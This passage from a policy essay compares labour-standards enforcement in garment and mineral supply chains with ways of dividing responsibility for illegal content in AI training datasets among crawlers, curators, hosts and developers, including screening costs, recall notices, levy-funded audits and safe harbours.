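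The effects of the French and German laws on garment workers are much harder to measure. Neither law requires companies to publish results for each factory, as the Accord did, so researchers cannot easily compare suppliers covered by the laws with others. Germany's Act has applied only since 2023, and the regulator barely enforces it. France's law is older, but its first full judgment, against La Poste, did not concern clothing. A good study would compare factories that sell mainly to French or German buyers with similar factories that don't, starting before each law took effect. Without such a study, improvements in company plans do not show that working conditions have improved.

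### Xinjiang cotton

Xinjiang grows about a fifth of the world's cotton, and much of it reaches shops as clothing sewn elsewhere. *Laundering Cotton* (2021), a Sheffield Hallam University report, traced yarn and fabric from Chinese companies to manufacturers in countries such as Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Vietnam. Those manufacturers supplied more than 100 international brands. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has applied to clothes made in other countries with Xinjiang cotton since June 2022.

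The ban has not kept all of the cotton out. Laboratories can estimate where cotton grew by comparing the chemical traces left in it by soil and water with reference samples. US customs officers had 86 such tests done between December 2022 and May 2023, and 13 (15%) gave results consistent with Xinjiang. Two testing companies, Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19% of 822 products from American and other retailers in 2023 and early 2024. Over half of the products that tested positive had labels listing only the United States as their origin.

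These figures show that some banned cotton still gets through, but not how much the ban has reduced the trade, because nobody ran the same tests on comparable goods beforehand. Both testing companies also sell tracing services, so they benefit if people think labels are unreliable.

Nobody can establish whether fewer people in Xinjiang are now forced to work, because there are no independent inspections there. Manufacturers can use cotton from elsewhere in clothes for the United States and keep using Xinjiang cotton in clothes for China and other countries without a ban, in which case the same people would still be picking the cotton.

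### What made enforcement work

The Accord introduced four measures together: inspectors whom the factories did not pay, published results, multi-year commitments from buyers, and a promise to make repairs affordable. Its success therefore cannot show which of them mattered.

The Gujarat experiment and the smaller bias that Short and colleagues found make a fairly strong case for independent inspectors. But independence is not enough, since a certifier can be independent of a brand and still miss a locked fire exit. It is also not always necessary. Nike taught suppliers lean manufacturing, a way of organising production with less waste, and *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) followed more than 300 factories in 11 countries. Adopting lean manufacturing was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in violations, mostly on wages and hours, without any new system of outside inspection.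 It made no difference to health and safety, the Accord's main concern.

A credible threat to stop buying seems to matter more than the form of the agreement. The Alliance gave unions no power to enforce its promises and made weaker commitments on funding, yet it reported a repair rate at least as high as the Accord's, though it had the advantage of coordinating with the Accord. A single brand can also make a credible threat. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) compared Gap suppliers that narrowly failed an audit with those that narrowly passed. According to Boudreau's summary of the research, failing led factories to improve only when it carried a threat of fewer orders. Many buyers don't tie orders to labour standards. Amengual and Distelhorst (2019) found that another North American retailer did not give factories more orders when their standards improved.

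The effect of publishing results is harder to assess because none of these studies varied publication alone. Publication plausibly helped unions and journalists see which factories were behind schedule. Public pressure can also work without inspections. According to research that Boudreau cites, campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok in the 1990s led Indonesia's government to raise minimum wages, and real wages rose substantially without a significant loss of jobs.

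The evidence that outside money matters is weaker than the Accord's design might suggest, because Bangladeshi factories made most of the repairs largely at their own expense. They did so partly because refusing would have lost them many of their best customers at once. A factory that exported little or was already losing money would have had less reason and less money to make the repairs.

Practical help for suppliers has a better record, although it was not central to the Accord. Nike's suppliers improved when they learned to plan their work, and the committees Boudreau studied had the most effect where managers already talked to workers. Buyers can use threats to make a badly run factory set up a committee, but its managers still need to know how to use it. Better Work, run by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank Group, combines inspections with advice and training,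 and *Labour standards compliance in the global garment supply chain* reports that it appears to have improved compliance.

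## How responsibility could be divided along the chain

Unlike a clothing brand, which usually knows which factory sews its shirts, a model developer may know nothing about the people who chose its training data, and they may never have heard of the developer. The rules that now require someone to check or describe the data apply almost entirely to the developer. There are good reasons for that, but also for giving some of the work to others in the chain.

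### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems in 1996. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains, Nissenbaum saw that the most visible cause of a mishap is often separate from the decisions that led to it. For example, developers downloaded the abuse images that LAION-5B linked to, but LAION had decided which links to publish and how strictly to filter them.

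Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem is harder when several organisations contribute, because each controls its own part and usually none controls the whole. They use "accountability" to mean that an organisation explains its conduct to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator. But most organisations can see only a step or two along the chain. They call this limit the accountability horizon. A developer training on a recaptioned version of LAION's list can find out that LAION made the original, and perhaps that the addresses came from Common Crawl, but is unlikely to know anything about the websites at those addresses.

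Cobbe and colleagues mostly discuss companies that sell access to models, and they offer no concrete proposals, but they warn against assigning a duty to an organisation that cannot perform it. Under the draft EU AI Act they examined, a customer that used a model for a purpose its maker had not intended could have become responsible for how the maker had trained it. The customer could not have complied, though it could have pretended to, and the maker would have had no obligations. A duty on curators to guarantee that their links lead to nothing illegal would fail for a similar reason, because whoever controls a web address can replace the picture there.

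For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, from academic researchers to engineers working on finished products. The interviewees readily acknowledged possible harms, but nearly always expected someone else in the chain to deal with them. One compared general research tools to pipe-making machinery, and did not see how the machinery's maker could stop a customer from turning a pipe into a gun barrel. Another had built translation demonstrations from ready-made components, and thought the client who put the service into use was ultimately responsible. Widder and Nafus took these views to be sincere beliefs rather than excuses.

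Widder and Nafus connect the tendency to disavow ethical accountability to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without understanding what is inside. Modularity saves a lot of work, but Widder (2023) explains in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that it also scatters the knowledge needed to judge whether a dataset is sound. Widder and Nafus found some of their interviewees through existing contacts, so the study can't show how common this attitude is. The attitude does match what Common Crawl, LAION and Stability AI have said publicly about their roles in the chain.

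Widder suggests, among other remedies, stating more clearly who is responsible for which task. That would also help within organisations. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions under which AI accountability fails into 20 themes. One is that a company spreads responsibility across so many teams and managers that nobody has to answer for the result. A law that places a duty on "the developer" may therefore achieve little unless the developer also has to name the person in charge of that duty.

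### Five tests for placing a duty

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes to allocate responsibility according to each organisation's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. In a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, asks who has the relevant information, who has the best incentive to act and who could act most effectively. Brown also wants regulators to keep down the overall cost of fixing problems. With the idea of leverage from due diligence law, these proposals suggest five tests:

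- Control: who decides whether an item enters the data or the model?
- Knowledge: who knows that the item is illegal or harmful, or could easily find out?
- Benefit: who gains from using the data?
- Leverage: who can change what the other organisations do?
- Cost: who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Under the cost test, the duty goes to the organisation whose check costs the least per unit of harm avoided, which legal scholars call the cheapest cost avoider. A $1,000 check that keeps out 500 illegal files costs $2 a file, so it is better value than a $100 check that keeps out ten, at $10 a file. The cost should include the value of lawful material lost through false positives, and the harm should include every copy, since removing one file from a dataset with 20 users prevents up to 20 copies.

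| Test | Crawler | Dataset curator | Host | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | What enters the archive | What enters the dataset | Its own copy, and who can download it | What the model learns from |
| Knowledge | Address and date of each page | How it chose and filtered the data | Complaints and download records | What it used, and how the model behaves |
| Benefit | Little, if a non-profit | Little, if a volunteer group | Some, if a company | Usually the most |
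| Leverage | Can set terms of use | Can set terms of use | Can refuse to distribute a dataset | Strong if it funds the crawler or curator, otherwise weak |
| Cheapest at | Excluding whole websites | Checking items in a shared dataset | Passing on complaints and warnings | Checking data that nobody else has seen |

The tests conflict most over curators and developers. LAION had to download each picture anyway to score its caption, so comparing it with a hash list would have added relatively little work, and everyone who used the dataset would have benefited. If the duty falls on whoever can do the check most easily, it belongs to the curator. But LAION's volunteers gave the dataset away, while companies built products with it, so the duty belongs to the developer if it falls on whoever benefits most. The conflict would be much less serious if developers could pay the curator, or someone else,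 to check the data once.

If a duty depends on what an organisation actually knows, the organisation can avoid it by not looking, as American law on abuse images allows. The duty should instead depend on what the organisation could have learned at a reasonable cost. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that organisations keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, so they should also have a duty to share it.

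Hosts have a lot of leverage but know little about what the datasets contain. Portnoff and Simpson call hosting and search "untapped chokepoints", meaning libraries of models and search engines that make abusive tools easy to find. Dataset libraries are in a similar position. Hugging Face can't see the pictures behind a list of links, but it could refuse to publish a large list until the curator stated how it had checked the pictures. A curator who objected could still use a file-sharing site, though fewer developers would find the dataset there.

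How responsibility should be divided also depends on the content. The crawler or curator is best placed to exclude pirated novels, because a developer may no longer have the web addresses the text came from. For intimate images shared without consent, the most useful duty is to accept complaints and pass them on. Bad medical advice is dangerous in a model that answers patients' questions but useful in one that detects misinformation, and only the developer knows which kind of model it is building.

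### What a second check adds

Suppose a curator assembles a dataset containing 3,000 illegal items and screens it before publication. The screen catches 60% of these items, leaving 1,200. Twenty developers then train on the published dataset, and each developer's own screen also catches 60% of illegal items.

If the two screens make unrelated mistakes, an item that got past the curator is no more likely than any other to get past the developer. The developer therefore catches 720 of the remaining 1,200 and is left with 480. If both use the same list in the same way, the developer's screen misses exactly what the curator's missed, and all 1,200 remain. In general, the number left is

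N(1 − a)(1 − b)

where N is the number of illegal items, a is the share that the curator catches, and b is the share of the remainder that the developer catches. In the example, b is 0.6 with unrelated screens and zero with identical ones.

Real screens fall somewhere in between. In LAION's clean-up, two more lists added 522 links to the 1,714 that the Stanford list had matched. Different classifiers may also have learned from similar pictures. If so, they could miss the same material, such as a larger share of the abuse of Black children than of other children.

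Now suppose that each scan costs $50,000, whoever does it.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Illegal items left in each developer's copy | Cost of the added scans per illegal copy prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curator scans once | $50,000 | 1,200 | $1.39 |
| All 20 developers then repeat the curator's scan | $1,050,000 | 1,200 | No further copies prevented |
| All 20 developers instead run a different scan | $1,050,000 | 480 | $69 |
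| One auditor runs a different scan for all of them | $100,000 | 480 | $3.47 |

Repeating the curator's scan wastes a million dollars. A different scan is useful, but if 20 developers each run it separately, together they pay 20 times as much as they would for one shared auditor.

This assumes that the developers receive the files the curator checked. With a link dataset, each developer downloads the pictures again, and some may have changed. The curator could deal with this by publishing an exact hash of every file that passed, as LAION was able to do for its own dataset from March 2023. If a downloaded file has the same hash, the curator's result still applies, so the developer needs to scan only the files that don't match. Many wouldn't match because a website had recompressed them, but scanning those would still take less work than scanning everything.

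### A duty on the crawler

A check at the crawler would affect many models at once, because most of the language models Mozilla examined were trained on data from Common Crawl. The crawler can also exclude whole websites by address, which organisations later in the chain can't do reliably if the addresses have been lost.

Common Crawl rarely stores images, so it can't check most of those that end up in datasets like LAION-5B. It also serves researchers who need the hateful pages that a developer might want to remove. Common Crawl has 18 staff and might close if it couldn't afford to comply. Universities and small companies would then lose the crawl they use, while Google and OpenAI would still have their own. The public would also lose an archive that anyone can search for bad pages.

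Legislators could avoid most of this by keeping the duty narrow. They could require crawlers to exclude sites on hotlines' lists, keep each page's address with it and act on valid removal requests, but not to judge whether lawful pages are suitable for training. The same duty would then apply to companies that crawl for themselves. Rebuilding old archive files would remain expensive, so the law might let most removals wait for a scheduled rebuild, but not removals of abuse images. Crawlers would still collect illegal images from large general sites, so their checks would be useful but incomplete.

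### A duty on the curator

The cost test supports giving the duty to curators, as the $1.39 in the example illustrates. Curators also choose the filter, the threshold and the licence, and when they remove a link, they protect everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. If developers had the duty instead, the shared dataset would remain unchanged for the next developer who uses it.

Volunteers might stop publishing datasets, and developers would then rely more on private collections, which outsiders cannot audit. A law that punished LAION but ignored a company with the same links on its own servers would discourage the openness that made Thiel's audit possible. Some curators might publish anonymously through file-sharing sites, where nobody could send them a complaint.

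A duty that grows with the size and risk of the dataset would reduce this danger. Someone who publishes their own photographs of 10,000 birds hardly needs a hash list, but someone who collects billions of links from the open web does. A volunteer group could reasonably be required to use the free tools available to it, describe its checks and answer complaints within a fixed time. Hugging Face waited seven months for a LAION engineer to reply, a delay unrelated to the cost of scanning. However, the law would also have to give curators access to hash lists and protect them if they briefly held an illegal file while checking it. Otherwise, volunteers would have a duty to screen that they may not be able to fulfil legally.

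Curators who combine other people's datasets may also lack records of where the data came from. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) describes "datasets of datasets" that bundle hundreds of collections and often lose the records of each one's origin. The curator of such a bundle can scan the files but may not be able to answer a complaint about one website. A duty to preserve existing records would be easy to meet if curators followed it from the start, but nearly impossible to meet years later.

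Some curators will have disbanded or changed jobs by the time anyone finds a problem in their dataset. A duty on curators cannot protect people when no one maintains the dataset, so a host or developer has to be able to act without the curator.

### A duty on the developer

The developer usually has the most money and gains the most from the data. Everything it trains on passes through computers it controls, including any pictures that changed after the curator checked them. A duty on developers would also cover private crawls, which have no outside curator.

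Some lawyers go further and have already argued for strict or enterprise liability in response to the problem of many hands, according to a review of Cobbe, Veale and Singh's article in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm even if it had not been careless. Enterprise liability makes the business as a whole responsible, so nobody has to identify the employee at fault. A victim could then claim without working out who chose, filtered and copied a picture, and the developer would have a financial reason to choose well-screened datasets.

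That reason applies only if someone can find out what data the developer used. According to BABL AI's *OECD Maps Data Collection Mechanisms Driving AI Training*, a summary of an OECD report, most developers of foundation models are reluctant to disclose their training datasets because of legal risk and competition. Greater liability would increase the legal risk and so would probably make developers more secretive. A person whose medical records a company has copied can't sue over a dataset they don't know about. Strict liability would then fall mainly on the developers who had disclosed their data.

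The law could instead make secrecy worse for developers than disclosure. It could require developers to keep detailed records that a regulator may inspect in confidence, and allow courts to presume that a developer without records had used the disputed item. The EU's product liability rules and the American ban on Xinjiang goods both use presumptions to deal with missing evidence. A developer could also give the regulator a hash of the whole dataset when training begins. If the developer later showed an auditor a cleaner version, the hashes would not match. The hash would not prove that the developer had trained on that dataset and no other, so inspectors would still need access to the training records.

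These measures would help small developers less. A university team that trains a modest model on a public dataset may have no more money than the volunteers who made the dataset. Twenty such teams should not each have to pay for a scan that one organisation could do for all of them.

### Layered duties and shared liability

Legislators could give each organisation a different duty instead of making one responsible. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the guidance behind the child-safety commitments, already does something like this. Under it, developers should choose their sources responsibly, and both developers and "data hosting platforms" should detect, remove and report abuse material. The guidance applies that term to a crawler (Common Crawl), a curator (LAION) and a host (Hugging Face). A developer that finds abuse material in an existing dataset should also notify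 the dataset's curators.

Layered checks can catch more than any single organisation would, and a developer could not excuse itself by pointing to a curator's mistake. But Thorn's guidance advises developers to scan a new dataset if they "cannot determine" whether anyone has audited it for abuse material, so a developer that finds an audit can presumably skip the scan, however poor the audit was. For example, a developer might well have accepted a scan of LAION-5B that used only the IWF's list, although that scan would have missed nearly all the links that LAION later removed. The guidance would be safer if it required developers to check which lists and methods the auditor had used.

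Layered duties could also bring back the problem of many hands. Each organisation might do a little and assume that the others had done the rest, and after a failure each could produce evidence that it had complied. European data protection law has a related difficulty because it requires organisations that jointly control personal data to agree on who does what. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that this can work when the organisations don't know of each other. LAION, for example, would have found it hard to negotiate with everyone who downloaded its list.

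The law should probably set each organisation's tasks rather than leave the organisations to agree on them. Decisions by the EU's Court of Justice suggest a sensible limit on each organisation's responsibility. As Cobbe and colleagues summarise them, an organisation can be responsible for personal data it never had access to if it influenced how others used the data, but it is not usually responsible for stages it did not influence. A curator who holds only links to pictures could therefore be responsible, because it determines which pictures developers download, but it would not be responsible for whatever developers do with their models.

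Victims also need someone who can pay. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full sum from any responsible organisation, which can then claim the other organisations' shares from them. Suppose a court awards a victim $100,000, holding the developer 70% responsible and the curator 30%. The victim can collect the full amount from the developer, which can then claim $30,000 from the curator. If the curator is a volunteer group with no money, the developer bears that loss instead of the victim.

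The same rule would let a victim demand all $100,000 from the volunteers, which might deter curators who have no lawyer. Insurance might not solve this. Brown cites a US review which found that cyber insurers lacked the data and expertise to do much to reduce security breaches, and insurers presumably know even less about training data. Legislators could limit a non-commercial curator's liability to its own share, or exempt it unless it had ignored a specific warning. The victim could still recover the whole sum from a commercial developer.

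An organisation that wants more data but also has to remove bad data has conflicting aims. *What's my role?* (2024) describes Thompson's remedy for such conflicts, which is to create separate oversight bodies and split conflicting responsibilities between organisations. This is an argument for having an outsider run one of the screens of training data. Using an outsider would also make the two screens less likely to share mistakes.

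### What carries over from minerals and garments

Common Crawl and Hugging Face could be control points for open data, as smelters are for metal. It is unclear how much of the total data supply passes through them, partly because researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations supply which (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026). Companies with their own crawlers can bypass both, much as Congolese gold bypasses regulated buyers on its way to Dubai. Checking only open data could therefore push developers towards private data, where problems are harder to find.

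Training data can be easier to trace than ore, because copying a file doesn't have to erase its origin as smelting does. A crawler can record the address of every page, and a curator can keep that record attached. A hash is also harder to misuse than a tag on a sack, because a hash moved to a different file would obviously not match it. But a hash doesn't show where a file came from, so someone could still record a false address. Training most resembles smelting, because nobody can reliably tell from the finished model which files went into it.

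Data auditors can also recheck exactly what an earlier auditor examined, which factory inspectors can't do. If managers send underage workers home for the day, the inspector may never learn who was there. But an auditor can scan the same stored files again next year with a longer hash list and a better classifier. Datasets that store only links lose some of this advantage as the pictures disappear, although old hashes still allow exact matching.

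The main disadvantage is that copies of a dataset can keep circulating after its makers withdraw it, as happened with DukeMTMC, whereas a factory that closes stops making shirts. The threat of a boycott persuaded Bangladeshi factories to make repairs, but it has little force against the curator of a free dataset. Developers could threaten to withdraw funding, and hosts could refuse to distribute the dataset, but these threats would have no effect on a curator who needs neither funding nor a host.

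AI developers are as likely to abandon open datasets as companies were to stop buying minerals from Congo. This would not cause hardship like the miners', but it would leave small research groups with less data and less money to keep it clean. A law should therefore not accept avoidance of all public datasets as proof of diligence.

Supplier codes of conduct are no more reliable for data than for metal. Brown compares dataset documentation with attempts to keep illegal Brazilian gold out of electronics. In 2021, Brazil's federal police found that illegal gold from the Kayapó people's land might have ended up in phones, tablets and Xbox consoles, even though technology companies had supplier codes and audit processes. Apple replied that it had directed the removal of more than 150 smelters and refineries since 2009. Removing an exposed supplier is better than keeping it, but it depends on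 someone outside the company finding the problem, and there may be no such person for a private dataset.

### Passing source addresses upstream

A developer that finds an illegal file should send its address to a hotline and also to the curator, who can remove the entry for everyone else. Keeping the addresses takes little disk space. At 50 bytes each, the addresses of all 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B would take about 290 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

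The duty needs two limits. Addresses of abuse images must go to the hotline and curator privately, because offenders could use a public list to find the images. Developers should also pass on only matches that a qualified reviewer has confirmed, or state clearly that nobody has confirmed them. Given Amazon's million mistaken reports, a curator could plausibly delete many lawful pictures because a developer had set its matching threshold too low.

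This duty passes the cost test more easily than almost any other. But automated matching would rarely find intimate images or personal data, so the duty would achieve little for them unless developers also accepted and forwarded complaints from the public.

### Recall notices

When a curator removes something illegal from a dataset, the people who already have copies need to be told. European data protection law contains a version of this duty. Brown notes that Article 17(2) of the GDPR requires an organisation that must erase personal data it has made public to take reasonable steps to inform others who are using it. Finding everyone who has a copy is difficult because anyone can download an open dataset without giving a name.

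Hosts are best placed to forward notices to people who have downloaded a dataset. They could ask anyone downloading a large or risky dataset for a contact address, as LAION now asks for their affiliation. This would deter some users, and notices would not reach people who got their copies from someone else. Curators of derived datasets would have to forward notices to their own users, and they can do that only if they know which datasets they drew on.

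A recall notice that listed the illegal items would be dangerous because, like a public list of addresses, it would help people find them. LAION avoided this by removing millions of other entries at the same time, so that comparing the old and new versions would not reveal which items were illegal. Most recall notices could withdraw the old version and set a deadline for users to replace it, without listing the items.

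Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it, which is useful for judging what a recall can achieve. For the patient whose medical records were in LAION-5B, a recall could stop some further copying. Fully correcting the harm might mean retraining every model that had learned from the records, since Longpre and colleagues report that methods for removing data from a finished model often fail to remove all of it or damage the model in other ways. A recall notice would not compensate the patient, and it would have prevented the harm only for developers who had not yet started training.

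Recall notices are useful mainly because a developer that receives one can't claim ignorance of the problem. If it still trained on the old version of the dataset, it would be much easier to hold responsible than a developer that had never heard of the problem.

### Jointly funded independent audits

In the example, one independent scan cost $50,000 and benefited 20 developers, so an equal share would be $2,500 each. Any one of them might refuse to pay and use the cleaned dataset anyway. If enough refused, nobody would commission the scan. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Legislators could base it on developers' revenue, so that a university team would pay little or nothing. The Accord similarly charged clothing brands according to their purchases.

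The scheme could also copy the Gujarat experiment by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having some of their work rechecked. Rechecking would be especially easy because a second auditor can scan the same files. Only the few bodies that may lawfully handle abuse images could do the final review, so the levy would probably also have to pay for more reviewers at hotlines.

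Such an audit should report its methods and results in detail, because a certificate alone would tempt developers to treat the dataset as permanently clean. Owners of private datasets would need to pay for separate audits. Nobody else can examine those datasets, so a scheme that covered only open ones would miss much of the problem.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour could encourage people to look for illegal material by protecting those who follow a stated procedure. Brown describes a model for this in the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy, which aimed to stop software makers from disclaiming liability by contract, set a standard of care and shield companies that took reasonable measures to secure their products. A similar policy for data would prevent a commercial supplier from using its terms to pass all the risk to its customers, but protect it if it had screened its data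 properly.

Curators most need protection from prosecution for briefly holding an abuse image while they find, report and delete it. The PROACTIV bill seems to protect them only from lawsuits, which would leave them afraid of prosecution. The conditions for protection from prosecution would have to be specific enough to exclude offenders who claimed to be researchers. They could include registering beforehand, keeping a log that inspectors can read, and deleting or reporting confirmed images within days.

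The procedure also has to be demanding enough to justify the protection it gives. If hash matching against any list were enough, a company could choose the shortest list and gain immunity with very little effort. Requiring at least two substantially different lists would help, as would reviewing the standard every year, since a procedure that was good in 2026 may be poor by 2030. Anyone who ignored a confirmed warning should lose the protection.

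A safe harbour should preserve some of a victim's claims. It could protect a careful developer from prosecution and punitive damages but leave it liable to compensate the person in the picture. The developer would still have a reason to do more than the procedure required, and the victim could be compensated for a mistake that even a careful organisation had missed.
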